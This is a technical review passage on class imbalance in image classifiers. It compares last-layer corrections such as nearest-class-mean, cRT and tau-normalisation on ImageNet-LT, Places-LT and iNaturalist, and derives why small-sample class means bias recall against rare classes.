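Minority collapse requires the network to misclassify training images, but many networks classify them all correctly. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) analyses this second case. It also lets the optimiser choose the features freely, but it studies the maximum-margin solution. In that solution, every training image has a logit of $1 - 1/K$ for its own class and $-1/K$ for each of the others, up to a common scale, regardless of class size.

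What class size does change is how the weight vectors and the features share the work. Large classes get long weight vectors and short features, while small classes get the reverse. If half of the classes are large and half small, and $s = \sqrt{(R+1)/2}$, then

$$\frac{\|w_{\text{large}}\|^2}{\|w_{\text{small}}\|^2} = \frac{(K-2)\sqrt{R} + s}{K - 2 + s}, \qquad \cos(w_{\text{small}}, w'_{\text{small}}) = \frac{s-2}{s + K - 2}$$

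This gives a theoretical reason for the longer weight vectors that Kang and colleagues observed in large classes. With ten classes, the theory predicts these values:

| | Ratio 1 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector length, large class ÷ small class | 1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Class mean length, large class ÷ small class | 1 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Angle between weight vectors of two small classes | 96° | 70° | 48° |
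| Angle between means of two small classes | 96° | 103° | 104° |

The small classes' weight vectors move closer together, but their class means move slightly further apart. The wider spacing between means favours NCM, at least on the training images.

The table also makes it possible to work out where the two rules start to disagree. Take the boundary between a large class and a small one at a ratio of 100. Under either rule it passes through the midpoint between the two class means, but the two boundaries are tilted by 53° relative to each other. They agree on the training images, which all sit at the means, and can disagree on new images that lie to one side. NCM with cosine similarity differs more. Moving in a straight line from the small class's mean to the large class's, one crosses its boundary 75% of the way along instead of halfway, because cosine similarity ignores the fact that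 the small class's mean is longer. (With only two classes, the geometry is the balanced one at any ratio, so all these rules agree.)

Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that when classes are equal in size, the strength of the L2 penalty changes only the scale of the solution. With unequal sizes and more than two classes, it also changes the shape, and the pattern of equal logits appears only as the penalty goes to zero. They also show that, in their model, minority collapse cannot happen at a finite imbalance ratio if the penalty is below 1/2.

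This may not contradict the VGG13 result, where the penalty was only 0.0005, because Thrampoulidis and colleagues add the penalty to the sum of the losses, whereas Fang and colleagues add it to their average. With about 35,000 images, 0.0005 on the average is equivalent to 17.5 on the sum, which is far above 1/2. The comparison is loose, since real networks penalise the weights of the earlier layers and not the features themselves, but it suggests that ordinary weight decay may be strong in this sense.

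In tests on CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets, with imbalance ratios up to 100, trained networks came closer to this geometry than to the balanced one. They approached it slowly at a ratio of 100, and their features matched it less well than their weight vectors did. The theory is therefore less reliable for the features, which are the part of the network that NCM uses.

### Test features that lie away from the training features

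Both models describe only training images, so they don't account for the fact that new images of a rare class may fall in a different part of feature space from the training images of that class. *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies this difference, called feature deviation.

Hou, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning*, measured the distance between each class's mean features on training images and on test images, and found that it grew as classes got rarer. Some of that growth is sampling error, because an average of five images is imprecise even when the features are good. But sampling error shifts a mean in no particular direction, and Hou and colleagues report that the test features of a rare class drift towards similar common classes, often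 several at once. For example, the features of some test images of the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a rare class, moved towards the golden retriever, and others moved towards the flat-coated retriever.

This drift gives NCM its own bias towards common classes. Suppose the training means of a rare and a common class are four standard deviations apart, so that the NCM boundary is two standard deviations from each. If the test images of both classes centre on their training means, recall is 97.7% for both. If the rare class's test images centre a quarter of the way towards the common class, they are only one standard deviation from the boundary, and recall falls to 84%. If they centre halfway, recall falls to 50%. Recall on the common class remains 97.7% in all three cases.

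This error can't be detected from the training features. Once a class has collapsed, the features of its five training images are nearly identical, so their mean looks exact. A last layer retrained on the same features has the same error.

Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, trace the drift to the order in which a network learns. They trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 5,000 images and smallest 50. For much of training, it assigned most of the 50 images to larger classes, and it fitted them only near the end. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's features is

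$$\big(\sigma(w\cdot f(x)) - y\big)\,w$$

where $\sigma(w\cdot f(x))$ is the predicted probability of the common class, and $y$ is 1 for the common class and 0 for the rare one. If the network gives every image a 99% probability of being common, a rare image's features receive a push 99 times as strong as a common image's. Ye and colleagues argue that these strong pushes carry the rare training images further than necessary, using details that new images do not share.

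Their remedy supports the explanation. During training, they blend the features of common-class images with those of other images but keep the labels unchanged, so that the network cannot fit the common classes first. In a test with two classes of 5,000 images and two of 50, ordinary training produced a clear gap between training and test features, and blending reduced it. The test is mainly an illustration, because it used only two features so that the results could be plotted.

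Rare classes may also depend on too few features. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) reports that in a network trained on imbalanced CIFAR-10, only two or three features mattered for some rare classes. If a new image lacks one of those features, the logit for its class is much lower. The paper suggests that common classes use more features because their examples are more varied. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) measures the gap between training and test features for each class, and also attributes the gap in rare classes to a lack of varied examples.

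### The evidence that the features are good enough

The ImageNet-LT experiments of Kang and colleagues are evidence against this view. The table shows their results as percent recall for each class group. The first four rows use different ways of sampling training images. Square-root sampling picks a class with probability proportional to the square root of its size, and progressive sampling moves gradually from ordinary to class-balanced sampling. The last four rows start from the network in the first row and retrain some or all of it.

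| Training | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Square-root sampling | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Progressive sampling | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Retrain last layer only | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| Retrain last layer and last block | 61.4 | 45.8 | 24.5 | 48.9 |
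| Retrain everything, low learning rate | 61.9 | 45.6 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Retrain everything, usual learning rate | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |

Training the whole network with class-balanced sampling gives almost the same many-shot recall as using that sampling only to retrain the last layer (cRT). On few-shot classes, however, cRT's recall is 11.5 points higher. Balancing the batches while the features are being learned therefore lowers recall on the few-shot classes, which balancing is meant to improve.

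Retraining everything at the usual rate lowers scores on the many-shot classes by six points and on the few-shot classes by only two and a half. Overfitting to a few rare images should harm the rare classes most, so some of the damage must be to features that the common classes depended on.

However, every network in the table learned from the same imbalanced images, so the comparison shows only that ordinary sampling is the best of these ways to learn features from such data. Features learned from balanced data could still be better. Even with a retrained last layer, few-shot recall is less than half of many-shot recall.

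A stricter test would train one network on balanced data and another on imbalanced data, then put the same kind of last layer on both. Kim and Kim's 11-point gap between features from CIFAR-10-LT and from the full dataset comes close, but the two datasets also differed in size. *Deep Over-sampling Framework for Classifying Imbalanced Data* (2017) compares two such networks on images of digits, using a nearest-neighbour classifier on their features. With imbalanced training, both precision and recall fell for most of the rare classes. But the features may not have caused the drop, because nearest-neighbour classifiers can favour common classes simply because those classes supply more neighbours. A test that isolated the effect of imbalance on the features would hold the total number of images fixed and use a balanced last layer for both networks.

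Ordinary sampling does not always learn the best features. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared it with class-balanced sampling on ImageNet-LT and three datasets with an imbalance ratio of 100. On MNIST-LT, a long-tailed set of handwritten digits, few-shot recall was zero with ordinary sampling and 77.7% with class-balanced sampling. On a long-tailed FashionMNIST, it was zero and 82.8%. Class-balanced sampling also beat cRT by a wide margin on both datasets. Class-balanced sampling and cRT both balance the last layer, so the difference between them must come from the features. On CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, cRT did best, as Kang and colleagues would expect.

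Shi and colleagues think that backgrounds explain the split. Digits and pictures of clothes contain little besides the object, whereas photographs contain much that has nothing to do with the label, and repeating the same few photographs teaches the network their backgrounds. To test this, they coloured each digit image from a common class with one of ten colours at random, but gave all images of a rare class the same colour. Class-balanced sampling then did worse than ordinary sampling on both common and rare classes.

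The colour experiment is persuasive evidence about backgrounds. The experiment with uncoloured digits probably exaggerates how badly ordinary sampling does, because Shi and colleagues gave that network only two features so that they could plot them. Ten class means need nine dimensions to be equally spaced. In two dimensions they can't be, and the large classes take up more of the space.

### How both sides can be right

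Differences in the degree of imbalance explain much of the disagreement. ResNet-18 merged the small classes completely at an imbalance ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, while the standard long-tailed benchmarks have ratios between 10 and about 1,000. These thresholds come from ten-class datasets with only two class sizes and may not carry over exactly, but the benchmarks are probably below the point where the features no longer separate the small classes and a new last layer cannot help. At the benchmark ratios, the class means can stay apart even when the weight vectors move close together, and correcting the last layer then recovers a good deal of recall.

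Feature deviation grows gradually as the number of images falls, with no such threshold, so it can limit few-shot recall on the same benchmark where a new last layer gives a large improvement. Yuan's results on CIFAR-100-LT similarly depend on the degree of imbalance. Class-balanced sampling harmed every group of classes at an imbalance ratio of 100, but only the head and medium classes at 50.

Subtracting the log prior equalised recall across the three groups on iNaturalist but not on ImageNet-LT, so the number of images is not the only thing that matters. The network may be able to recognise a rare bird using features it learned from hundreds of other birds, while fewer classes closely resemble a rare household object. None of the experiments above tests this directly.

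### Pre-trained features and light fine-tuning

A large pretrained model has already learned its features before it sees the imbalanced data. If those features stay frozen, training cannot push the training images of rare classes away from new images of the same classes. The mean of five images is still imprecise, but it no longer has this systematic drift.

Fine-tuning the whole model can bring the drift back. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted CLIP to long-tailed data with the logit-adjusted loss, which should have corrected for the class prior. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy on head classes but lowered it on tail classes, compared with training only a last layer on frozen features. Overall accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.9% on ImageNet-LT and from 48.5% to 46.4% on Places-LT.

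By one measure the fine-tuned features were better. Features of different classes were almost at right angles, which should make the classes easy to separate. But within tail classes, the distances between features followed one distribution on the training images and another on the test images. Shi and colleagues show why logit adjustment cannot correct for this. If $s_y(x)$ is the logit that suits the balanced test set, the logit that suits the training set is

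$$s_y(x) + \log\pi_y + \log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x\mid y)}{P_{\text{test}}(x\mid y)}$$

up to an amount that all classes share. Logit adjustment assumes that the last term is zero. For a new tail image that lands away from its class's training features, the term is negative, and the class scores too low. It also varies from image to image, so no fixed offset per class can cancel it.

Changing fewer weights avoids most of the damage. Shi and colleagues randomly selected a small share of the weights in each of CLIP's matrices and trained only those. Training 0.1% of them improved accuracy substantially, while training larger shares risked lowering accuracy, even with the best learning rate for each. This light fine-tuning separated the classes about as well as full fine-tuning and matched its accuracy on head classes, but it kept the training and test distributions alike and did better on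 tail classes. Because the weights were chosen at random, the results suggest that how much the model changes matters more than which parts change.

The last layer still needs initial weights, and class means are an obvious choice. Shi and colleagues object that computing them requires a pass over the training data and that tail classes have too little of it. One image is enough to compute a mean, so the second objection is about reliability. They instead initialise the layer with CLIP's features for a written description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". These features serve as a prototype for the class, and their quality does not depend on how many training images the class has.

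The CLIP experiments of Shi, Wei and Li and of Mor and Carmon showed that a last layer trained on frozen features is still biased towards head classes. But class means can replace that layer, or logit adjustment can correct its bias.

Pretraining also does not help when the pretrained features do not separate the classes. Shi and colleagues found that on iNaturalist, CLIP without further training was good at identifying an organism's kingdom or phylum but poor at identifying its species.

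## How much recall the nearest-class-mean rule moves from common to rare classes

If the features still separate the rare classes at benchmark levels of imbalance, replacing the last layer with class means should recover some of their recall. Kang and colleagues measured how much recall the rare classes recover and how much the common classes lose. For each dataset, they compared the original last layer with the four replacements on the same frozen features, so differences within a dataset come only from the last layer.

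The ImageNet-LT results use a ResNeXt-50 trained for 90 epochs, the iNaturalist 2018 results use a ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs, and the Places-LT results use a ResNet-152 pretrained on the full ImageNet. All figures are percent recall on balanced test sets.

| Dataset | Last layer | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | ERM softmax | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
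| | cRT | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| | τ-normalisation | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| | Learnable weight scaling | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |
| | NCM | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| Places-LT | ERM softmax | 45.7 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 30.2 |
| | cRT | 42.0 | 37.6 | 24.9 | 36.7 |
| | τ-normalisation | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| | Learnable weight scaling | 40.6 | 39.1 | 28.6 | 37.6 |
| | NCM | 40.4 | 37.1 | 27.3 | 36.4 |
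| iNaturalist 2018 | ERM softmax | 75.7 | 66.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| | cRT | 73.2 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| | τ-normalisation | 71.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| | Learnable weight scaling | 71.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| | NCM | 61.0 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 |

(Kang and colleagues give two slightly different overall figures for cRT on ImageNet-LT and on iNaturalist. The table has the ones that agree with the group figures.)

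On ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, NCM raises few-shot recall by about 20 points. It lowers many-shot recall by 9 points on ImageNet-LT and 5 on Places-LT. On iNaturalist, it raises few-shot recall by less than 2 points, lowers many-shot recall by 15, and does worse overall than the classifier it replaces.

### Working the ImageNet-LT change through the class counts

Weighting each group's change by its share of the 1,000 classes, as counted by Sharma and colleagues, gives the change in mean recall:

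$$0.391\times(-9.3) + 0.473\times 7.8 + 0.136\times 20.4 = -3.64 + 3.69 + 2.77 = 2.82$$

The nearest-class-mean rule gets about 1,820 fewer many-shot test images right, but 1,840 more medium-shot images and 1,390 more few-shot images. The net gain is about 1,410 out of 50,000 images, or 2.8 points of overall accuracy. The measured change is 2.9 points, and rounding and slightly different group cutoffs can account for the difference.

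The medium-shot classes matter more here than the 20-point rise on few-shot classes might suggest. Their gain alone cancels the many-shot loss, because there are so many of them. Without it, NCM would have lowered mean recall slightly, however impressive the few-shot result looked. (On test images in the training proportions, the same shifts would lower accuracy.)

The trade-off is better on Places-LT, which has 132 many-shot, 162 medium-shot and 71 few-shot classes. Given these group sizes, the many-shot loss lowers mean recall by 1.9 points, while the medium-shot and few-shot gains raise it by 4.3 and 3.7 points.

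The ImageNet-LT result varies little among reasonably large networks. Across six networks with 50 to 152 layers, NCM lowered many-shot recall by 8.8 to 10.9 points, raised few-shot recall by 20.4 to 23.2, and raised mean recall by 2.7 to 3.5. With a ten-layer network, mean recall rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%, but cRT reached 41.8% on the same features. So NCM can improve mean recall only slightly even when another classifier can improve it much more using the same features.

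### Why the same rule loses on iNaturalist

One reason is that the ERM classifier's recall is already more even across classes on iNaturalist, where its few-shot recall is 14 points below its many-shot recall, compared with 58 points on ImageNet-LT. We can infer from the group and overall figures that roughly 10% of the species are many-shot, 50% medium-shot and 40% few-shot. With these shares, the many-shot loss lowers mean recall by about 1.5 points, the medium-shot loss lowers it by another 1.7, and the few-shot gain raises it by only 0.6.

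But a small bias would explain a small gain, not a loss. Few-shot recall also had room to improve, since τ-normalisation raised it by 7.6 points on the same features.

NCM removes the advantage of the common classes and also replaces the trained weight directions with simple averages. τ-normalisation keeps the directions and changes only the lengths, so it can serve as an intermediate case between the ERM classifier and NCM. The table gives the change in mean recall, in points.

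| Dataset | From ERM to τ-normalisation | From τ-normalisation to NCM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | +5.0 | −2.1 | +2.9 |
| Places-LT | +7.7 | −1.5 | +6.2 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | +3.5 | −6.2 | −2.7 |

The change can be split in other ways, but in this split most of the difference between the datasets comes from replacing learned directions with class averages. This replacement lowers recall about three times as much on iNaturalist as on ImageNet-LT.

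Kang and colleagues did not test why, but closely related species are a plausible cause. Suppose two species have means at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first feature varies a lot within each species, with a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because it responds to pose or lighting. The second varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.5. NCM counts both features equally and gets 63% recall on each species. The best linear boundary relies mostly on the second feature and gets 84%. A trained classifier can learn to rely on the second feature, but NCM can't because it uses only the class means, which don't measure how much each feature varies within a species.

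A trained weight vector also depends on images of other classes. When the classifier gives a rare warbler too high a score on an image of a common warbler, gradient descent pushes the rare warbler's weight vector away from that image. The rare warbler's mean, however, depends only on its own few images. This may be why NCM scores 6 points below τ-normalisation even on iNaturalist's few-shot species.

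The number of feature dimensions may be a further constraint. The means of 8,142 species would need 8,141 dimensions to be equally far apart, but a ResNet-50 produces only 2,048 features. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-LT would need 999 dimensions, which is well within that limit.

Longer training narrows the gap in mean recall between NCM and the ERM classifier. On iNaturalist, NCM's mean recall after 90 epochs was 3.5 points lower than the ERM classifier's for a ResNet-50 and 3.1 points lower for a ResNet-152. After 200 epochs, it was 2.7 and 1.7 points lower. Neural collapse would have this effect, since it aligns the weight vectors with the class means. NCM still had lower mean recall than the ERM classifier in all six combinations of network and training length that Kang and colleagues tried.

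### Class means against retrained and rescaled layers

On ImageNet-LT, NCM has roughly the same recall as the other replacements on few-shot classes but lower recall on many-shot classes. Compared with the ERM classifier, cRT raises few-shot recall by 19.7 points and lowers many-shot recall by 4.1, while NCM raises few-shot recall by 20.4 points and lowers many-shot recall by 9.3. NCM's mean recall is 2.3 points below cRT's, and the many-shot classes account for 2.0 of those points.

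The amount of data per class probably explains this. From five images of a class, a trained layer can learn little beyond their average, so NCM loses little by using the average. From several hundred, the layer can learn a much better boundary than the average gives.

Kang and colleagues also tried a softmax layer that compares angles, as their NCM does, but learns its weight vectors. It scored 60.4% on many-shot, 46.8% on medium-shot and 29.3% on few-shot classes. NCM scored lower in every group, by 3.8, 1.5 and 1.2 points, so learning the weight vectors helped most for classes with many training images.

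The other datasets do not follow this pattern exactly. On Places-LT, NCM falls between cRT and τ-normalisation on both many-shot and few-shot classes. On iNaturalist, NCM scores lower than all three alternatives in every group.

### The power τ as a dial

τ-normalisation can produce many different trade-offs, which a single row per method cannot show. Kang and colleagues reported recall on Places-LT for three values of τ, chosen in different ways. The first row below is the ERM classifier, which corresponds to τ = 0 apart from its offsets.

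| Places-LT | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM softmax | 45.7 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 30.2 |
| τ = 0.52 | 42.6 | 38.3 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
| τ = 0.6 | 41.4 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 37.4 |
| τ = 0.8 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| NCM | 40.4 | 37.1 | 27.3 | 36.4 |

Raising τ from 0.52 to 0.8 increases few-shot recall by 9.1 points and lowers many-shot recall by 4.8 points. Mean recall changes by only 1.1 points, so someone who cares about common scenes might well prefer 0.52.

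Varying τ also allows a fairer comparison with NCM, at equal few-shot recall. Interpolating between the rows for Places-LT suggests that τ-normalisation should reach NCM's few-shot recall of 27.3% at a τ of about 0.66, with many-shot recall of 40.3% and medium-shot recall of 39.7%. NCM has practically the same many-shot recall, but its medium-shot recall is 2.6 points lower. On ImageNet-LT, τ-normalisation with τ = 0.7 has higher recall than NCM in all three groups.

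Recall is more sensitive to τ on iNaturalist. For a network trained for 90 epochs, increasing τ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered many-shot recall from 69.0% to 65.6% and raised few-shot recall from 63.6% to 65.9%. Plain NCM has no such setting, although adding a multiple of the log class prior to its scores would give it one.

Even with stronger features, raising few-shot recall lowers many-shot recall. In *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared last layers on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, using features from a well-regularised network. The ordinary layer had 78.7% many-shot recall but only 14.3% few-shot recall. τ-normalisation lowered many-shot recall by 4.0 points and raised few-shot recall by 20.0 points, while post-hoc logit adjustment lowered many-shot recall by 3.2 points and raised few-shot recall by 16.7.

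Learnable weight scaling barely helped in that comparison, raising few-shot recall only to 16.3%. That looks like a contradiction of its success on ImageNet-LT, but Kang and colleagues learned the multipliers on class-balanced batches, and the formula that Lu and colleagues give for the method includes no such balancing. If they trained the multipliers on ordinary batches, nothing pushed them towards the rare classes. (Their row for class-balanced sampling repeats the ordinary layer's figures to two decimal places. It is probably a copying error, and I would not count it as evidence about cRT.)

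Lu and colleagues also argue that weight length is an unreliable measure of the bias. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the lengths without changing any prediction. They instead measure how far a class's average logit on its own images exceeds its average logit on all other images. The methods that made this gap more equal across classes tended to have higher mean recall.

### Retraining after Balanced Softmax

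Terven and colleagues asked whether the last layer still favours common classes after training with Balanced Softmax, which already corrects for the class prior. They trained networks with that loss for 200 epochs, then froze the features and trained only the last layer for another 40 epochs. Each batch in this second stage had eight images from each of up to 16 randomly chosen classes. On ImageNet-LT, the second stage uses each image of a five-image class about 500 times and each image of the largest class about twice. The table gives averages over three runs. The cRT row uses features trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

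| Dataset | Method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | Balanced Softmax | 61.9 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
| | Balanced Softmax, retrained | 57.2 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 41.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | cRT | 65.2 | 50.5 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| | Balanced Softmax | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| | Balanced Softmax, retrained | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
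| | Balanced Softmax, retrained | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

Retraining raised few-shot recall by 5.15 points on CIFAR-100-LT, 6.92 on ImageNet-LT and 9.78 on Places-LT. Few-shot recall rose in every run, on every dataset and imbalance ratio Terven and colleagues tried. But on ImageNet-LT, many-shot recall fell by 9.1 points and medium-shot recall by 2.9, and overall accuracy dropped from 51.01% to 49.37%. Overall accuracy rose slightly on Places-LT, but the gain is within the variation between runs.

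These group figures are not comparable with those of Kang and colleagues. Terven and colleagues describe the usual cutoffs, but their overall accuracy matches the plain average of the three group figures, as it would if each group held a third of the classes. A third of ImageNet-LT is 333 classes, but only 136 classes have under 20 images. A few-shot group that large would include classes with more images, which would also explain why their plain cross-entropy network has 22.4% few-shot recall on ImageNet-LT, when Kang and colleagues found 7.7%.

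Terven and colleagues conclude that part of the remaining error on rare classes lies in the last layer. They may be right, but their retraining step combines class-balanced batches with Balanced Softmax, which corrects for class size twice and in theory gives the rare classes an advantage. On Places-LT, the retrained layer does have higher recall on the few-shot group than on the many-shot group. They did not try ordinary cross-entropy in the retraining step, so we can't tell from their results whether retraining improved the boundaries or just shifted them further in favour of the rare classes.

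The ImageNet-LT rows also show that classifiers with the same overall accuracy can differ widely in recall on common and rare classes. cRT and the retrained Balanced Softmax network both score 49.4% overall, but their few-shot recall differs by almost 13 points and their many-shot recall by almost 11.

Terven and colleagues tried to sharpen the boundaries further by generating artificial features near the boundary between each training image's class and its strongest competitor, using several prototypes per class to place them. On CIFAR-100-LT, few-shot recall fell from 25.1% to 20.7%. They think the artificial points pulled each rare class's weight vector towards regions that common classes already occupied, because the strongest competitor of a rare class is often a common one. In a single run with randomly chosen competitors, few-shot recall was 26.1%.

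### Recent results on wildlife, cells and larger models

Recent work on wildlife monitoring has concentrated on losses, although the field is an obvious use for a rule that finds rare classes. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, trained networks on camera-trap photographs of 48 kinds of animal, with each class capped at 100,000 images. Before the cap, more than half of the photographs were of domestic cows. With a schedule that lowered the learning rate whenever progress stalled, plain cross-entropy and the best loss designed for imbalance both reached 99.22% accuracy on the tail classes.

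On that test, the nearest-class-mean rule had almost no recall to move from common to rare classes. However, the random split can put nearly identical frames from one burst in both the training and test sets. On three other collections of camera-trap images, the same cross-entropy network was only 32% to 62% accurate. Liu and Burghardt found that recognition of some rare classes failed completely when the image collection changed in this way, whichever loss they used.

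*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes a closer parallel to replacing the last layer. It examines two cell types with only three training examples each.

In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a class-balanced linear classifier on the frozen features had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the model's own last layer trained with any of six losses. The linear classifier's recall was high, but its precision was low. It also learned from labelled test cells, so its scores measure what information the features contain, not how well a classifier could do with three training examples.

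On the standard image benchmarks, newer systems have raised few-shot recall without lowering many-shot recall. *CLEAR* (Lim, 2026) combined 15 networks, each trained with a different cap on the size of the common classes. On ImageNet-LT the combination reached 68.6% many-shot and 39.4% few-shot recall, compared with 56.6% and 28.1% for NCM. The comparison is rough because *CLEAR* trained for twice as many epochs as Kang and colleagues, though it used the same type of network.

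When Lim subtracted a small multiple of the log class size from the logits of the same 15 networks, recall still moved from common to rare classes. Many-shot recall fell by 1.5 points, few-shot recall rose by 4.1, and overall accuracy rose by 0.1.

Pretraining on much larger datasets has raised few-shot recall more than any change to the last layer in these experiments. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports 53.8% recall on the tail classes of Places-LT with a fine-tuned foundation model, compared with 31.8% for Kang and colleagues' best replacement for the last layer.

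## Whether class means carry a bias of their own, and what learned prototypes change

NCM gives every class the same prior, but it still favours common classes. The mean of a rare class is less accurate, and this error systematically makes the class look farther away than it is.

### Why a rare class looks farther away

Let $\mu_k$ be the true mean of class $k$ and $V_k$ its total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all its features. A new image of class $y$ differs from $\mu_y$ at random, and the estimated mean $m_k$ differs from $\mu_k$ at random and independently. The average squared distance between them is therefore

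$$E\,\|f(x) - m_k\|^2 = \|\mu_y - \mu_k\|^2 + V_y + \frac{V_k}{n_k}$$

The last term comes from the error in the class mean. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of that error is perpendicular to the line between the mean and the new image, so it increases the distance. The small part along the line is as likely to move the mean towards the image as away from it.

Suppose a rare class has 5 training images and a common class has 500. Each class has a total variance of 100, and the squared distance between their true means is 16.

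| New image from | Average squared distance to the rare mean | Average squared distance to the common mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rare class | 100 + 20 = 120 | 100 + 16 + 0.2 = 116.2 |
| Common class | 100 + 16 + 20 = 136 | 100 + 0.2 = 100.2 |

Images of the rare class are, on average, closer to the wrong mean. How much this reduces recall depends on how the variance is distributed. The next table is for normally distributed classes with the variance spread evenly over 100 dimensions. The true means are then four standard deviations apart, and a classifier using them would have 97.7% recall on both classes. The last two columns give the results after subtracting $V_k/n_k$ from each squared distance.

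| Images in the rare class | Rare recall, NCM | Common recall, NCM | Rare recall, corrected | Common recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 99.8% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 89% | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| 100 | 97% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

The bias is severe with five images and almost gone with 100. The correction removes the bias but not the noise in the mean, so recall with five images reaches only 90%.

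More dimensions make the bias worse. If the same total variance were spread over 2,048 dimensions, rare-class recall with five images would be about 8%, because the random variation in the comparison averages out while the penalty of 20 remains. Real features vary mostly along fewer directions, so this is an extreme case.

### The same fault in cosine similarity

The NCM that Kang and colleagues tested compares angles, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The error in a class mean makes the mean longer:

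$$E\,\|m_k\|^2 = \|\mu_k\|^2 + \frac{V_k}{n_k}$$

Mor and Carmon use this expression in their formula for the maximum-margin classifier. A new image's average dot product with its own class mean is $\|\mu_k\|^2$, however many images went into the mean. Cosine similarity divides this by the length of the mean, so the extra length shrinks the similarity by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|\mu_k\|^2}{\|\mu_k\|^2 + V_k/n_k}}$$

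If the squared length of the true mean is 20 and the total variance is again 100, the factor is 0.71 for five images and 0.995 for 500.

Whether this changes the answer depends on how similar the classes are. If both true means have a squared length of 20 and the squared distance between them is 16, their dot product is 12. A rare image then has an average score of $20/\sqrt{40} = 3.16$ for its own class and $12/\sqrt{20.2} = 2.67$ for the common one. The correct class scores higher on average, and in 100 dimensions recall is about 67% for the rare class and 99% for the common class.

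This advantage over Euclidean distance disappears if all classes share a large component in their features, as they usually do when features are never negative. Adding a shared component with a squared length of 80 changes the two scores to 9.13 and 9.19, and the common class wins on average. Subtracting the average of the class means from all features before comparing angles would remove the shared component.

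### Corrections from the statistics of small samples

Statisticians encountered this problem in gene-expression data, where a study may have thousands of measurements from a few dozen patients. Chan and Hall (2009), in *Scale adjustments for classifiers in high-dimensional, low sample size settings*, show that differences in spread can mask differences between means, and propose a simple adjustment. They find that class-mean methods need it mainly when training samples are small.

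Hall and Pham (2010), in *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data*, give the condition under which the uncorrected rule works for two classes as the number of dimensions grows. In terms of total variance, it is

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 > \left|\frac{V_1}{n_1} - \frac{V_2}{n_2}\right|$$

The example with five and 500 images does not meet this condition, since 16 is less than 19.8. When the condition fails and there are very many dimensions, the rule assigns nearly every input to the class with the smaller $V_k/n_k$. A nearest-neighbour classifier has a stricter condition, with $V_1 - V_2$ on the right-hand side, so collecting more data does not help it in the same way.

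The correction subtracts an estimate of the extra term. Aoshima and Yata (2013), in *A distance-based, misclassification rate adjusted classifier for multiclass, high-dimensional data*, extend it to any number of classes:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \Big[\|f(x) - m_k\|^2 - \frac{\hat{V}_k}{n_k}\Big], \qquad \hat{V}_k = \frac{1}{n_k - 1}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k}\|f(x_i) - m_k\|^2$$

This correction takes almost no compute and, like logit adjustment, changes only one number per class. With it, every class's error provably tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows, even with fixed class sizes, if the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise. In simulations with 10 and 20 training examples, a maximum-margin classifier had clearly unequal error on the two classes, while the corrected rule did well on both.

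The theory applies only partly to long-tailed images. Hall and Pham prove that the corrected rule can detect differences about as small as any classifier can, but they assume that the classes have similar numbers of examples. The estimate $\hat{V}_k$ also requires at least two images per class. If the network has pulled a rare class's training features close together but the features of new images still vary, the estimate is too small, and the correction subtracts too little for rare classes, which need it most.

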